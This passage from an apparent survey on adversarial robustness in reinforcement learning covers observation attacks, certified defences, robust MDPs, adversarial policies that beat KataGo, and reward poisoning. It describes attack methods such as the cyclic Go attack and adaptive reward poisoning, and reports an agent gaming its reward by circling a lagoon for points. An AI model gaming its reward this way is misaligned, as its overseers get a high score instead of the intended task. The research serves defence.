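$$\nu(\hat{s} \mid s) = \frac{p(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \exp\left(-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha\right)}{Z}$$

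Here $p$ is uniform over the permitted observations, $V(s,\hat{s})$ is the value the agent can expect if it is in $s$ but sees $\hat{s}$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the two permitted observations have values of 10 and 8, the adversary shows the more harmful one 88% of the time when $\alpha = 1$ and 55% of the time when $\alpha = 10$. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes uniform noise with the worst observation a gradient search can find.

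Nakanishi and colleagues compared these methods on the same four robots. Each result in the table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest average return under any of eight attacks. The second column gives millions of environment steps, with the figure for Ant in brackets. Most versions of ATLA and VALT here also used the SA penalty.

| Training | Steps | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
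|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 (10) | 5,917 → −128 | 3,018 → 871 | 3,895 → 540 | 5,628 → −404 |
| PPO with SA penalty | 5 (10) | 5,613 → 2,839 | 3,617 → 1,528 | 4,323 → 281 | 5,543 → 3,196 |
| ATLA | 10 (20) | 5,082 → 3,504 | 3,484 → 1,806 | 3,948 → 2,359 | 5,433 → 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 10 (20) | 5,137 → 3,235 | 2,522 → 1,020 | 3,370 → 1,625 | 5,350 → 2,700 |
| WocaR | 2 (10) | 4,388 → 1,566 | 3,689 → 1,575 | 4,579 → 3,791 | 5,501 → −637 |
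| SAC | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 10,985 → −51 | 3,199 → 2,979 | 5,866 → 337 | 6,583 → −1,953 |
| SAC with SA penalty | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 6,350 → 2,026 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 6,790 → 68 |
| SAC with learned adversary | 5.5–6.5 (13) | 7,487 → 1,823 | 3,359 → 3,198 | 3,493 → 1,343 | 6,351 → −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 6,027 → 4,647 | 3,297 → 3,212 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 6,332 → 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 0.5–1.5 (3) | 5,881 → 3,584 | 3,228 → 2,986 | 5,604 → 4,981 | 6,719 → 2,757 |

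VALT-EPS was the most robust on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the plain SA penalty had the best worst-case performance on Walker2d (with SAC) and Ant (with PPO). VALT-SOFT was the most consistent, ranking second on three robots and third on Hopper. WocaR again beat PA-ATLA on Walker2d but failed completely on Ant. The learning algorithm can matter as much as the defence. On Hopper, SAC without any defence withstood the attacks better than every defended PPO agent.

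Training for robustness also lowers performance on some tasks. Without attacks, ordinary SAC scored 10,985 on HalfCheetah, nearly twice as much as either version of VALT.

The scores depend heavily on which learned attacks the tester includes. On Walker2d, the PPO agent with the SA penalty kept a return of at least 3,967 under six of the eight attacks, including two adversaries trained by PPO. The other two, both adversaries trained by SAC, reduced it to below 300. An evaluation that used only PPO to train its adversaries would have rated this agent among the most robust. The SAC agents also faced an attack that used their own Q-functions, which PPO agents don't have, so the comparison between the two groups isn't quite even. Each figure comes from twenty episodes of the median agent from several training runs. Some figures varied widely between episodes, such as VALT-EPS's worst case on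 Ant, which was 1,487 with a standard deviation of 1,176.

### Keeping the task solvable

Attacking an agent from the start of training can prevent it from learning at all. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents while a critic attack altered their observations on half or all of the steps. The table shows the reward these agents later received without an attack.

| Robot | No attack in training | Attack on half the steps | Attack on every step |
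|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

Strong attacks during adversarial training can prevent an agent from learning, because it has to discover what earns reward. If false observations make an agent learning to walk fall over immediately, it never experiences walking and has nothing to learn from. A classifier doesn't have this problem because it gets the correct label for every altered image, however strong the attack. More training won't help the agent if the attack leaves no solution to find, as on the narrow bridge that Schott and colleagues describe.

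In the 2021 comparison, agents trained with a critic attack avoided collapse and learned to move, but they remained fragile. ATLA's adversary starts untrained and improves along with the agent, which probably gives the agent time to learn the task. VALT can also hinder learning. On Ant, training VALT-SOFT only on attacked experience made the agent too pessimistic to learn well. Nakanishi and colleagues found that an even mix of attacked and clean experience generally worked better.

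A weaker attack is an obvious remedy, but a strength that is right for open ground may be far too great for a bridge. Schott and colleagues therefore adjust the strength from state to state. Their reward-preserving attacks have to leave a fraction $\alpha$ of what is at stake within reach. For every state and action, the best policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn

$$Q_{\mathrm{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(Q_{\mathrm{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)\right)$$

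where $Q_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the best achievable value without an attack and $Q_{\mathrm{worst}}$ is the best achievable value under the strongest one.

Suppose a bridge is worth 100 normally and 0 under the strongest attack, while a longer route is worth 90 normally and 50 under the strongest attack. With $\alpha = 0.6$, an attack at the limit reduces the bridge's value to 60 and the longer route's to 74, so the agent learns to take the longer route. If the longer route were worth only 10 under the strongest attack, its value at the limit would be 58, and the agent would cross the bridge. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to performance without an attack.

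Nobody knows these best values for a neural network agent. Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the best policy, and train a critic to predict its return under perturbations of different sizes. At each step, the method tries forty sizes and finds the largest that leaves enough predicted return. It then draws the actual size at random, so that the critic also trains on weaker and stronger attacks.

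They tested this on HalfCheetah by fine-tuning a trained SAC agent for 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Agents trained at random strengths were robust to a wider range, but the agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more reward than they did at every strength, including zero. The result comes from one robot and three training runs per setting. The main comparison used the same one-step gradient attack in training and testing, so it shows little about how these agents would perform against a learned adversary. Training also took much longer than with VALT, which needed one million steps on the same robot.

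### Changes outside the bound

All these methods train an agent against a specified set of false observations, usually small changes to each number in the observation. Korkmaz found that adversarially trained policies can be less robust than ordinary ones to natural changes in their observations. Liang and colleagues cite her work for the more cautious claim that such policies may still be sensitive to new kinds of perturbation.

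Training a policy to withstand tiny changes in its observations does not ensure that it will withstand larger natural ones. Brightening a game screen by a tenth of the full scale changes each pixel by about 25 times the 1/255 bound used in the Atari tests, and a penalty computed within that bound does not limit the effect of so large a change. A policy might even become steady under tiny changes by relying on features that larger natural changes disturb.

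Oikarinen and colleagues found that RADIAL's protection carried over to unseen levels of ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. This eases the concern about unfamiliar scenes, but the attack was still PGD, with a bound of 5/255, so the test didn't cover the natural changes Korkmaz studied.

### Guarantees for one action

The convex relaxation used in SA training can prove that no permitted observation changes a particular action. If this holds for every step of an episode, the attacker can't alter the episode, so the return is guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues achieved this for Pong at 1/255. In BankHeist, 98.4% of actions had a proof, but if an attack changes one of the others, the agent may enter states that the tester never checked. In RoadRunner, fewer than half the actions had a proof, even though PGD did the agent no measurable harm, so the true worst case lies somewhere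 between what the proof guarantees and what the attack achieved.

CROP, a framework from 2022, certifies single actions by smoothing. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes how CROP averages each action's Q-value over many copies of the observation with added Gaussian noise. The average can change only gradually as the observation changes, so if there is a large gap between the best two actions, a small change in the observation can't alter the choice. The safe radius is calculated with the formula for smoothed classifiers, replacing the two class probabilities with the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

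Two good actions often have similar Q-values, which makes this radius small. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and averages of 0.7 and 0.6, the radius is about 0.014. Changing each of the 28,224 numbers in an Atari agent's input by 1/255 produces an $\ell_2$ change of about 0.66, nearly fifty times the radius.

### Guarantees for a whole episode

Randomized smoothing for classifiers compares two Gaussian noise distributions, each centred on a different fixed input and otherwise identical. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the largest possible difference between the classifier's behaviour on the two inputs.

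This comparison fails when an adversary acts over time. Suppose a smoothed agent adds random noise to its first observation, and the noise leads it to turn left instead of right. The adversary sees the turn and chooses how to alter the second observation based on it. The second alteration therefore depends on the first draw of noise, so the sequence of observations is no longer Gaussian noise around a fixed centre, and the classifier proof doesn't apply.

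Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof in 2021 with policy smoothing. Li and colleagues summarise the argument in two steps. First, for any adversary that makes random choices, some deterministic adversary does at least as much damage. Second, any deterministic adversary can be converted into one that uses its whole budget on a single number in the first observation, without weakening the worst case. That leaves one fixed change, so the comparison between two Gaussians works again. The reduction serves to bound the damage, and doesn't mean that a real attacker should concentrate on the first observation.

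Suppose the smoothed agent reaches a given return with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it. If the alterations over the whole episode have a combined $\ell_2$ length of at most $\epsilon$, the probability under attack is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed probability is 61% when $\epsilon = \sigma$ and 24% when $\epsilon = 2\sigma$. Repeating the calculation for many levels of return gives a lower bound on the average return.

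The budget covers the whole episode, so the protection at each step is very small. The 61% guarantee is for noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ and a budget of the same size. A Walker2d agent observes 17 numbers per step, so an attacker who spread this budget evenly over 1,000 steps could change each number by only about 0.0015. The attacks in the comparison above could change each by 0.05, about 33 times as much, and at that strength the formula guarantees practically nothing. More noise would enlarge the certified budget but worsen the agent's ordinary performance, because the agent has to act on the noisy observations.

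CROP also certifies total reward in two ways. One samples noisy episodes and computes a statistical lower bound. The other searches through the action changes an attacker could cause and their consequences, which gives a tighter bound without statistical uncertainty. This search can become very large, since two possible actions at each of twenty steps give about a million sequences.

Most work on certifying an agent's reward has aimed at the average return, and a good average can hide occasional disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify a risk-sensitive measure, the exponential utility

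$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\beta G)\right]$$

where $G$ is the return over the episode and a negative $\beta$ expresses aversion to risk. For example, a policy that earns 100 or 60 with equal probability averages 80, but with $\beta = -0.1$ its utility is only about 67. A policy that always earns 78 has a utility of 78 and would be preferable on this measure.

To certify this utility, Li and colleagues build on ReCePS, a 2024 method for average return. They replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set of all episode distributions within a given statistical divergence of the original. Finding the worst case over this larger set is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. Since the set includes every permitted attack, its worst case is a valid lower bound on the utility under attack, though it may be overly pessimistic.

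Li and colleagues also used the certificate to compare training methods. In standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained for average return, especially when the attacker's budget was large. As risk aversion in training increased, the bound first rose and then fell, as the policies became too cautious to earn much reward. The bound followed the same pattern when the certificate measured only average return, so even a designer who doesn't care about risk could benefit from some risk aversion in training.

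## Changed environments and hostile opponents

An agent can observe its environment accurately and still fail because the environment has changed. The floor may be more slippery than the one it trained on, someone may have left boxes in a corridor, or another player may be trying to make it lose. Correcting the agent's observations doesn't help in these cases because they are already accurate.

### Planning for the worst transition probabilities

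An ordinary MDP gives each action in each state one fixed probability for every next state. The robust MDP, which Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui set out in 2005, replaces these fixed probabilities with a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over next states. The agent plans as if the worst distribution in the set will apply, so the best value it can guarantee satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

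Suppose a robot has to choose between two corridors, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward. The fast corridor has a damp floor. The robot reaches a state worth 10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise falls and earns nothing. The slow corridor always leads to a state worth 8. An ordinary agent values the fast corridor at 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and the slow one at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so it takes the fast one. If the probability of falling could be anything from 0 to 0.3, the fast corridor's worst-case value is 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. This is less than 7.2, so a robust agent takes the slow corridor.

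This calculation is easy because the equation assumes sa-rectangularity, meaning that the uncertainty in each state-action pair is independent of the uncertainty in all the others. The search for the worst case then splits into one small problem per pair, and applying the equation repeatedly to an initial guess converges on the policy with the best worst case. Because the agent sees the true state, one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, which isn't always true when an adversary falsifies observations.

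The drawback of assuming independent uncertainty is that the worst case can combine conditions that never occur together. Suppose a robot earns 100 for crossing two bridges, and the wind blows from either the east or the west all day. An east wind gives the robot a 20% chance of falling off the first bridge and no chance of falling off the second, and a west wind does the reverse. In either wind, the robot gets across with probability 0.8, so the trip is worth 80. Under independent uncertainty, the worst case is an east wind at the first bridge and a west wind at the second, which lowers the value to 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64. The robot would therefore choose a detour worth 70, although crossing the bridges is worth 80 in either wind.

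Schott and colleagues show how far this caution can go in a small grid with a rewarded goal in one corner and several squares that end the episode with a penalty. When the set of possible disturbances was large, robust planning kept the agent away from the goal. With their reward-preserving attacks at $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent reached the goal. Under these attacks, the agent switches to a safer route roughly when the route's worst-case gain exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its loss in normal conditions. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent would give up 10 points of normal return for a worst-case gain of more than about 4.3.

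Another remedy is to look for the single worst setting of the whole environment, such as one friction value for every floor, as Active Domain Randomization (2020) does. This excludes impossible combinations, but Schott and colleagues point out that it also makes the worst setting harder to identify.

### Training against a disturbing force

Nobody can list every possible distribution for a robot that moves continuously. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead trains a second agent to disturb the robot by applying forces to it in a simulator. This adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. The two agents take turns training, and ATLA later used the same method for false observations.

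The limit on the adversary's forces serves the same purpose as the uncertainty set in a robust MDP. An adversary that can choose a new force at every step may also make the robot overcautious, for the same reason as in the example of the wind that changes direction between bridges. A robot that has learned to withstand pushes is not guaranteed to withstand changes that don't resemble a push.

### Objects in unexpected places

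Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied what happens when objects are out of place at the start of an episode. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks, here controlled by one policy, put onions in a pot, dish out the soup and deliver it. Before a game, the attacker could make up to three changes, each placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in an empty pot. Every resulting arrangement could also arise in normal play.

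To choose the changes, the attack records games in the normal kitchen and uses the policy's gradient to estimate how much each object would lower the probability of the actions the agent took. It then combines the objects with the largest estimated effects, leaving out those that often appear in normal games. The estimate ignores how one changed action leads to others, so worse arrangements may exist.

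The table gives scores averaged over the six kitchen layouts Wang and Liu tested. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a varied group of partners. The first two agents had extra training to match the number of training steps the defence used.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random objects | Objects chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Fictitious co-play | 393 | 76 | 32 |
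| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Self-play, then BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |
| Fictitious co-play, then BAT | 454 | 293 | 194 |

Random objects alone reduced the self-play agent's score by 88%. A kitchen that differs from the one in training is therefore enough to cause most of the damage, even without an attacker.

RADIAL, a defence designed for false observations, did little better under attack and lost a third of the normal score. The comparison puts RADIAL at a disadvantage because its training covered changes of at most 1/255 to each input, while placing an onion on a counter changes an input from 0 to 1. RADIAL was also the only established robust method tested, so the result doesn't show that RARL or ATLA would do as badly.

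Wang and Liu's own defence, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), starts with supervised learning, so that the agent can still earn some reward under attack. This stage trains the agent to act in a cluttered kitchen much as it did in the normal one. The targets are the original policy's action probabilities, slightly softened to leave the agent free to respond to the objects. For two actions, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.81 and 0.19. In the second stage, the agent learns from reward in a mixture of normal, random and attacked kitchens. This stage took 8 million steps, compared with 10 million for the original training.

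BAT raised the self-play agent's score under attack from 18 to 164 and improved its score in the normal kitchen. But an agent trained from the start on varied kitchens reached 129, and it beat the self-play agent with BAT on two of the six layouts, so much of the protection seems to come from variety in the starting conditions. Even with BAT, the agents lost more than half their score under attack, and the same attack method produced both the training examples and the test.

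### An opponent who makes only legal moves

Another player can disturb an agent throughout an episode without altering its sensors or code. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one opponent, the victim, play badly. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can train with ordinary reinforcement learning, just as an adversary that falsifies observations can.

Gleave and colleagues studied this threat in 2020 using simulated humanoids that had learned by playing against copies of themselves (self-play). Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that attackers in such simulations can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. The humanoids were also less skilled than people, so a better player might not have had the weakness.

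To test this, Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest public program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning. A tree search then examines possible continuations. The number of search steps, called visits, determines how much computation goes into each move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human player.

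The attacking program learns in much the same way as KataGo, but it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, because its own network would predict them badly. The attacker therefore needs to run KataGo's network but not to see its weights. Training starts against early, weak versions of KataGo, since an attacker that loses every game to the full version would learn little about how to win.

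The first successful attack exploited a detail of the computer scoring rules by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 test games.

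Training against this patched version produced a different attack, called the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo encircle a small group of the attacker's stones with a large ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates that it has over a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won all 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo without search, and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

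The attacker beats KataGo without being good at Go, and it loses to amateurs whom KataGo can beat. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 10% because it uses a higher estimate for KataGo.

### Why a person could copy the attack

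A person can learn to play the cyclic attack because it relies on KataGo's misjudgment of a whole class of shapes, so the exact moves don't matter much. A PGD attack on an image requires small, exact changes to thousands of pixels, which nobody could make by hand. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the attacking program's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone.

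The strategy also works on other programs. Wang and colleagues' attacking program, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make. People can adjust to a different opponent, and human players have since beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with cyclic attacks. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a public system and use it against a private one whose network they can't run.

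### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Robustness in Go needs its own definition because the attacker may play any legal move, so the disturbance has no small bound. Tseng and colleagues measure how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given win rate, as a share of the computation used to train the victim. An exact copy of the victim wins half its games against it, so the share needed for a 50% win rate can't exceed 100%. By their second standard, a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over at the critical moment and reliably save the game. Every program they tested failed, because an amateur can defeat a cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

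They tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table shows how often the attackers won as the defender searched more. The attackers always used 600 visits, and their share of computation includes training any earlier attacker they started from.

| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
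| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continued from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from an early attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the original attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
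| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker stopped winning, but retrained attackers won again. One exploited a new weakness with the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

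In February 2024, the developers added positions from both successful attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older cyclic attacker for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train the May version of KataGo. The retrained attacker won 75% of games against that version at 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack is therefore quite easy, but the defense doesn't work against variations that look almost the same to a person.

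For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. Further training then raised the attacker's win rate to 59% at 4,096 visits. Two separately trained attackers did well at 512 visits but won at most 5% of games at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder when KataGo searched more. It may also have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, because the version from before the nine rounds beat the defended version in 66% of games.

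The attackers with low win rates at 4,096 visits might have improved with more training. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original attacker still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without retraining, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. These results are evidence against the explanation that cyclic attacks worked because the convolutional network processed the board too locally.

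The attacker's total training took over four times as much computation as the transformer's, which weakens this last result as evidence. However, retraining the existing attacker took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. The transformer also misjudged a cyclic position on an 11 × 11 board, where distances are short, so a limited view of the board probably doesn't fully explain the vulnerability.

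### Does playing better make an agent harder to exploit?

The cyclic attacks on Go programs show that high average strength doesn't make an agent robust, at least with the way these programs are trained. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because the best programs are far stronger than people, an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves to choose from, and the agent is already trained to beat an opponent.

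Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer and a small convolutional network both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger. The attacker had trained mainly against strong versions of KataGo, and Wang and colleagues found that its strategy worked poorly on a much earlier version. Stronger agents may lose to it more often because they resemble the network it was trained to beat, rather than because strength itself creates weaknesses. Weaker agents may have other faults that nobody has looked for.

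Self-play is a more likely source of the problem. An agent that plays only copies of itself learns about the positions those copies create. If both sides misjudge rings of stones, neither tries to capture one, so nothing in their games corrects the mistake. Idealised forms of self-play avoid this in theory, because they lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of strategies, or using the methods behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that aims directly for an unexploitable strategy. They haven't tested either on Go.

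Network design may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the measured success rate of the cyclic attack was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one. But these games came from an existing attacker, and KataGo's defences had also stopped existing attackers before new ones defeated them. Both networks had also learned from a million human games instead of self-play, so the result may not apply to programs trained like KataGo.

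Training a defender against many different attacks also takes compute to produce those attacks. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 5,114 GPU-days to train attackers and 282 to train defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less compute because it searches for game situations that defeat a given agent without training an opponent. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example of each of many different kinds of solution, so it should be less likely to keep returning the same weakness. A related method, MAESTRO, chooses opponents and environments together during training, because an opponent that is harmless in one environment may be dangerous in another.

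## Corrupted rewards and poisoned experience

Poisoning a classifier corrupts examples in a fixed training set. If one label in a thousand is false, the other 999 are still there to outweigh it. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so a false reward that changes its policy also changes the data it collects next.

### How one false reward can last

Suppose a recommender can show article A, which always earns a reward of 0.5, or article B, which always earns 0.8. It tries each once and then keeps showing the one with the higher average so far. If an attacker lowers B's first reward to 0.4, the recommender shows A from then on and never receives another reward from B that could correct the error. Over the next 1,000 rounds, that single change of 0.4 reduces its total reward by 300.

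Exploration helps the recommender recover. If it picks an article at random in 10% of rounds, it shows B again after about 20 rounds on average. B's average then rises to 0.6, and the recommender switches to it. To prevent this, the attacker has to lower B's reward every time it appears, which happens about 50 times in 1,000 rounds. The attacker then changes rewards by a total of 20, and the recommender loses about 285.

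The attacker needs to change few rewards because it alters them only when the agent tries B, and the attack makes that rare. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) studies problems of this kind, with a choice of actions but no changing state. It proves that an attacker can make standard learning algorithms take an action of the attacker's choice in nearly every round, while the total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

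### How large the false rewards have to be

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, analysed Q-learning under an attacker who can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. Changing every reward by $\Delta$ shifts a discounted return by $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and in the long run no attack can move a Q-value further than this from its true value. The agent therefore still learns the best policy if

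$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \, \min_s \left[ Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a) \right]$$

where $Q^*$ is the true Q-function of the best policy $\pi^*$. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and every state has two actions whose Q-values differ by 2. The agent is safe if $\Delta$ is below 0.1. Another of their theorems shows that an attacker can impose any policy if $\Delta$ is above 1.9. Between the two values, these theorems don't settle the matter.

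Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the margin, but this helps only if the attacker's limit doesn't grow by the same factor.

An attacker who can see the agent's current Q-values can work much faster. If the attacker fixes the false rewards in advance, the attack has to wait for random exploration to reach every state, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. An attacker who adapts the false rewards as the agent learns can use them to lead it to the target states. Zhang and colleagues proved that the time needed for an adaptive attack grows only polynomially, provided that there are few target states and the attacker can make larger changes to the rewards. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh,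 2023) reports successful attacks on deep reinforcement learning by an attacker with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm.

Some problems can't be poisoned with a small total change to the rewards, even if the agent has no defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. To keep the total change small, the attacker leaves the target action's reward unchanged and makes the alternatives look worse. The features can make this impossible. In a one-step problem, suppose the target action's features are the average of those of two alternatives. Whatever the weights, the target's reward is then the average of theirs, so the attacker can't make both alternatives look worse than the target.

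Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turned this idea into a convex optimisation problem that determines whether an attacker can impose a given policy with tampering that becomes negligible per episode. They tested it on linear representations learned from three control tasks. The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases classified as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those classified as robust. But the same task could be vulnerable under one learned representation and robust under another, so the method doesn't establish whether the original task is robust. The proof of robustness also assumes one standard learning algorithm, and another might be easier to attack.

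### The corrupted reward channel

A reward can be false without an attacker. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. They model such errors by separating the true reward $\dot{R}$ from the reward the agent observes:

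$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\left(\dot{R}(s)\right)$$

Here $C_s$, the corruption in state $s$, leaves the reward unchanged in most states but may turn any reward into the maximum in others. Their example is a household robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower and always reads 1 there.

More data can correct random noise, because errors in both directions average out, but not the shower reading, which is equally wrong on every visit. The robot learns about the shower's reward only when it is in the shower, so nothing it observes elsewhere contradicts the sensor.

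Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can solve the problem without some assumption about the corruption. For every possible world, there is a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption cancels the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to an average of 1 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Every agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

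Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't by itself protect an agent. Everitt and colleagues constructed problems with at most two corrupt states and plenty of good ones, in which an agent does almost as badly as possible whether it maximises observed reward or tries to infer the true reward. Inference fails because the agent has no way to learn which states are corrupt.

Evidence from outside a state can solve this problem. The robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most $q$ states corrupt the agent's observations, and the agent can learn about each state's reward from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote gives the true reward. With two corrupt states, for example, at least three out of five observations are correct. This method handles faulty sensors, but the judgement of the person the robot asks may also be wrong or manipulated. That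 matters especially for language models trained on human feedback.

An agent without such evidence can limit the damage by optimising less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues' quantilising agent picks a random state from all those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step, where the best possible reward is 1. If up to 1% are corrupt, the limit is 0.19. These figures assume that good states are common and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues extended the method to other problems, but say that version is unsuitable for practical use.

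### What a regret bound permits

Other theoretical results apply when the total corruption from false rewards and altered transitions is at most $C$, and they give limits on how much an agent can lose. This loss, called regret, is the difference between what the best policy would have earned over $T$ episodes and what the agent earned.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gave an early bound on regret, the reward lost while learning. In that bound, the amount of corruption, $C$, multiplies the ordinary regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) made corruption a separate term. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduced that term to $C$, which matches the known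 lower bound. Its method, which doesn't need to know $C$, runs several learners, each prepared for a different amount of corruption, and does nearly as well as the one whose assumption fits best.

The table compares the bounds for small, finite problems over a million episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1. It leaves out logarithms and factors such as the number of states.

| Result | Regret bound | $C = 100$ | $C = 2{,}000$ |
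|---|---|---|---|
| *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* | $(1+C)\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 111,000 | No guarantee |
| Chen and colleagues | $\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 11,000 | No guarantee |
| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 1,100 | 3,000 |

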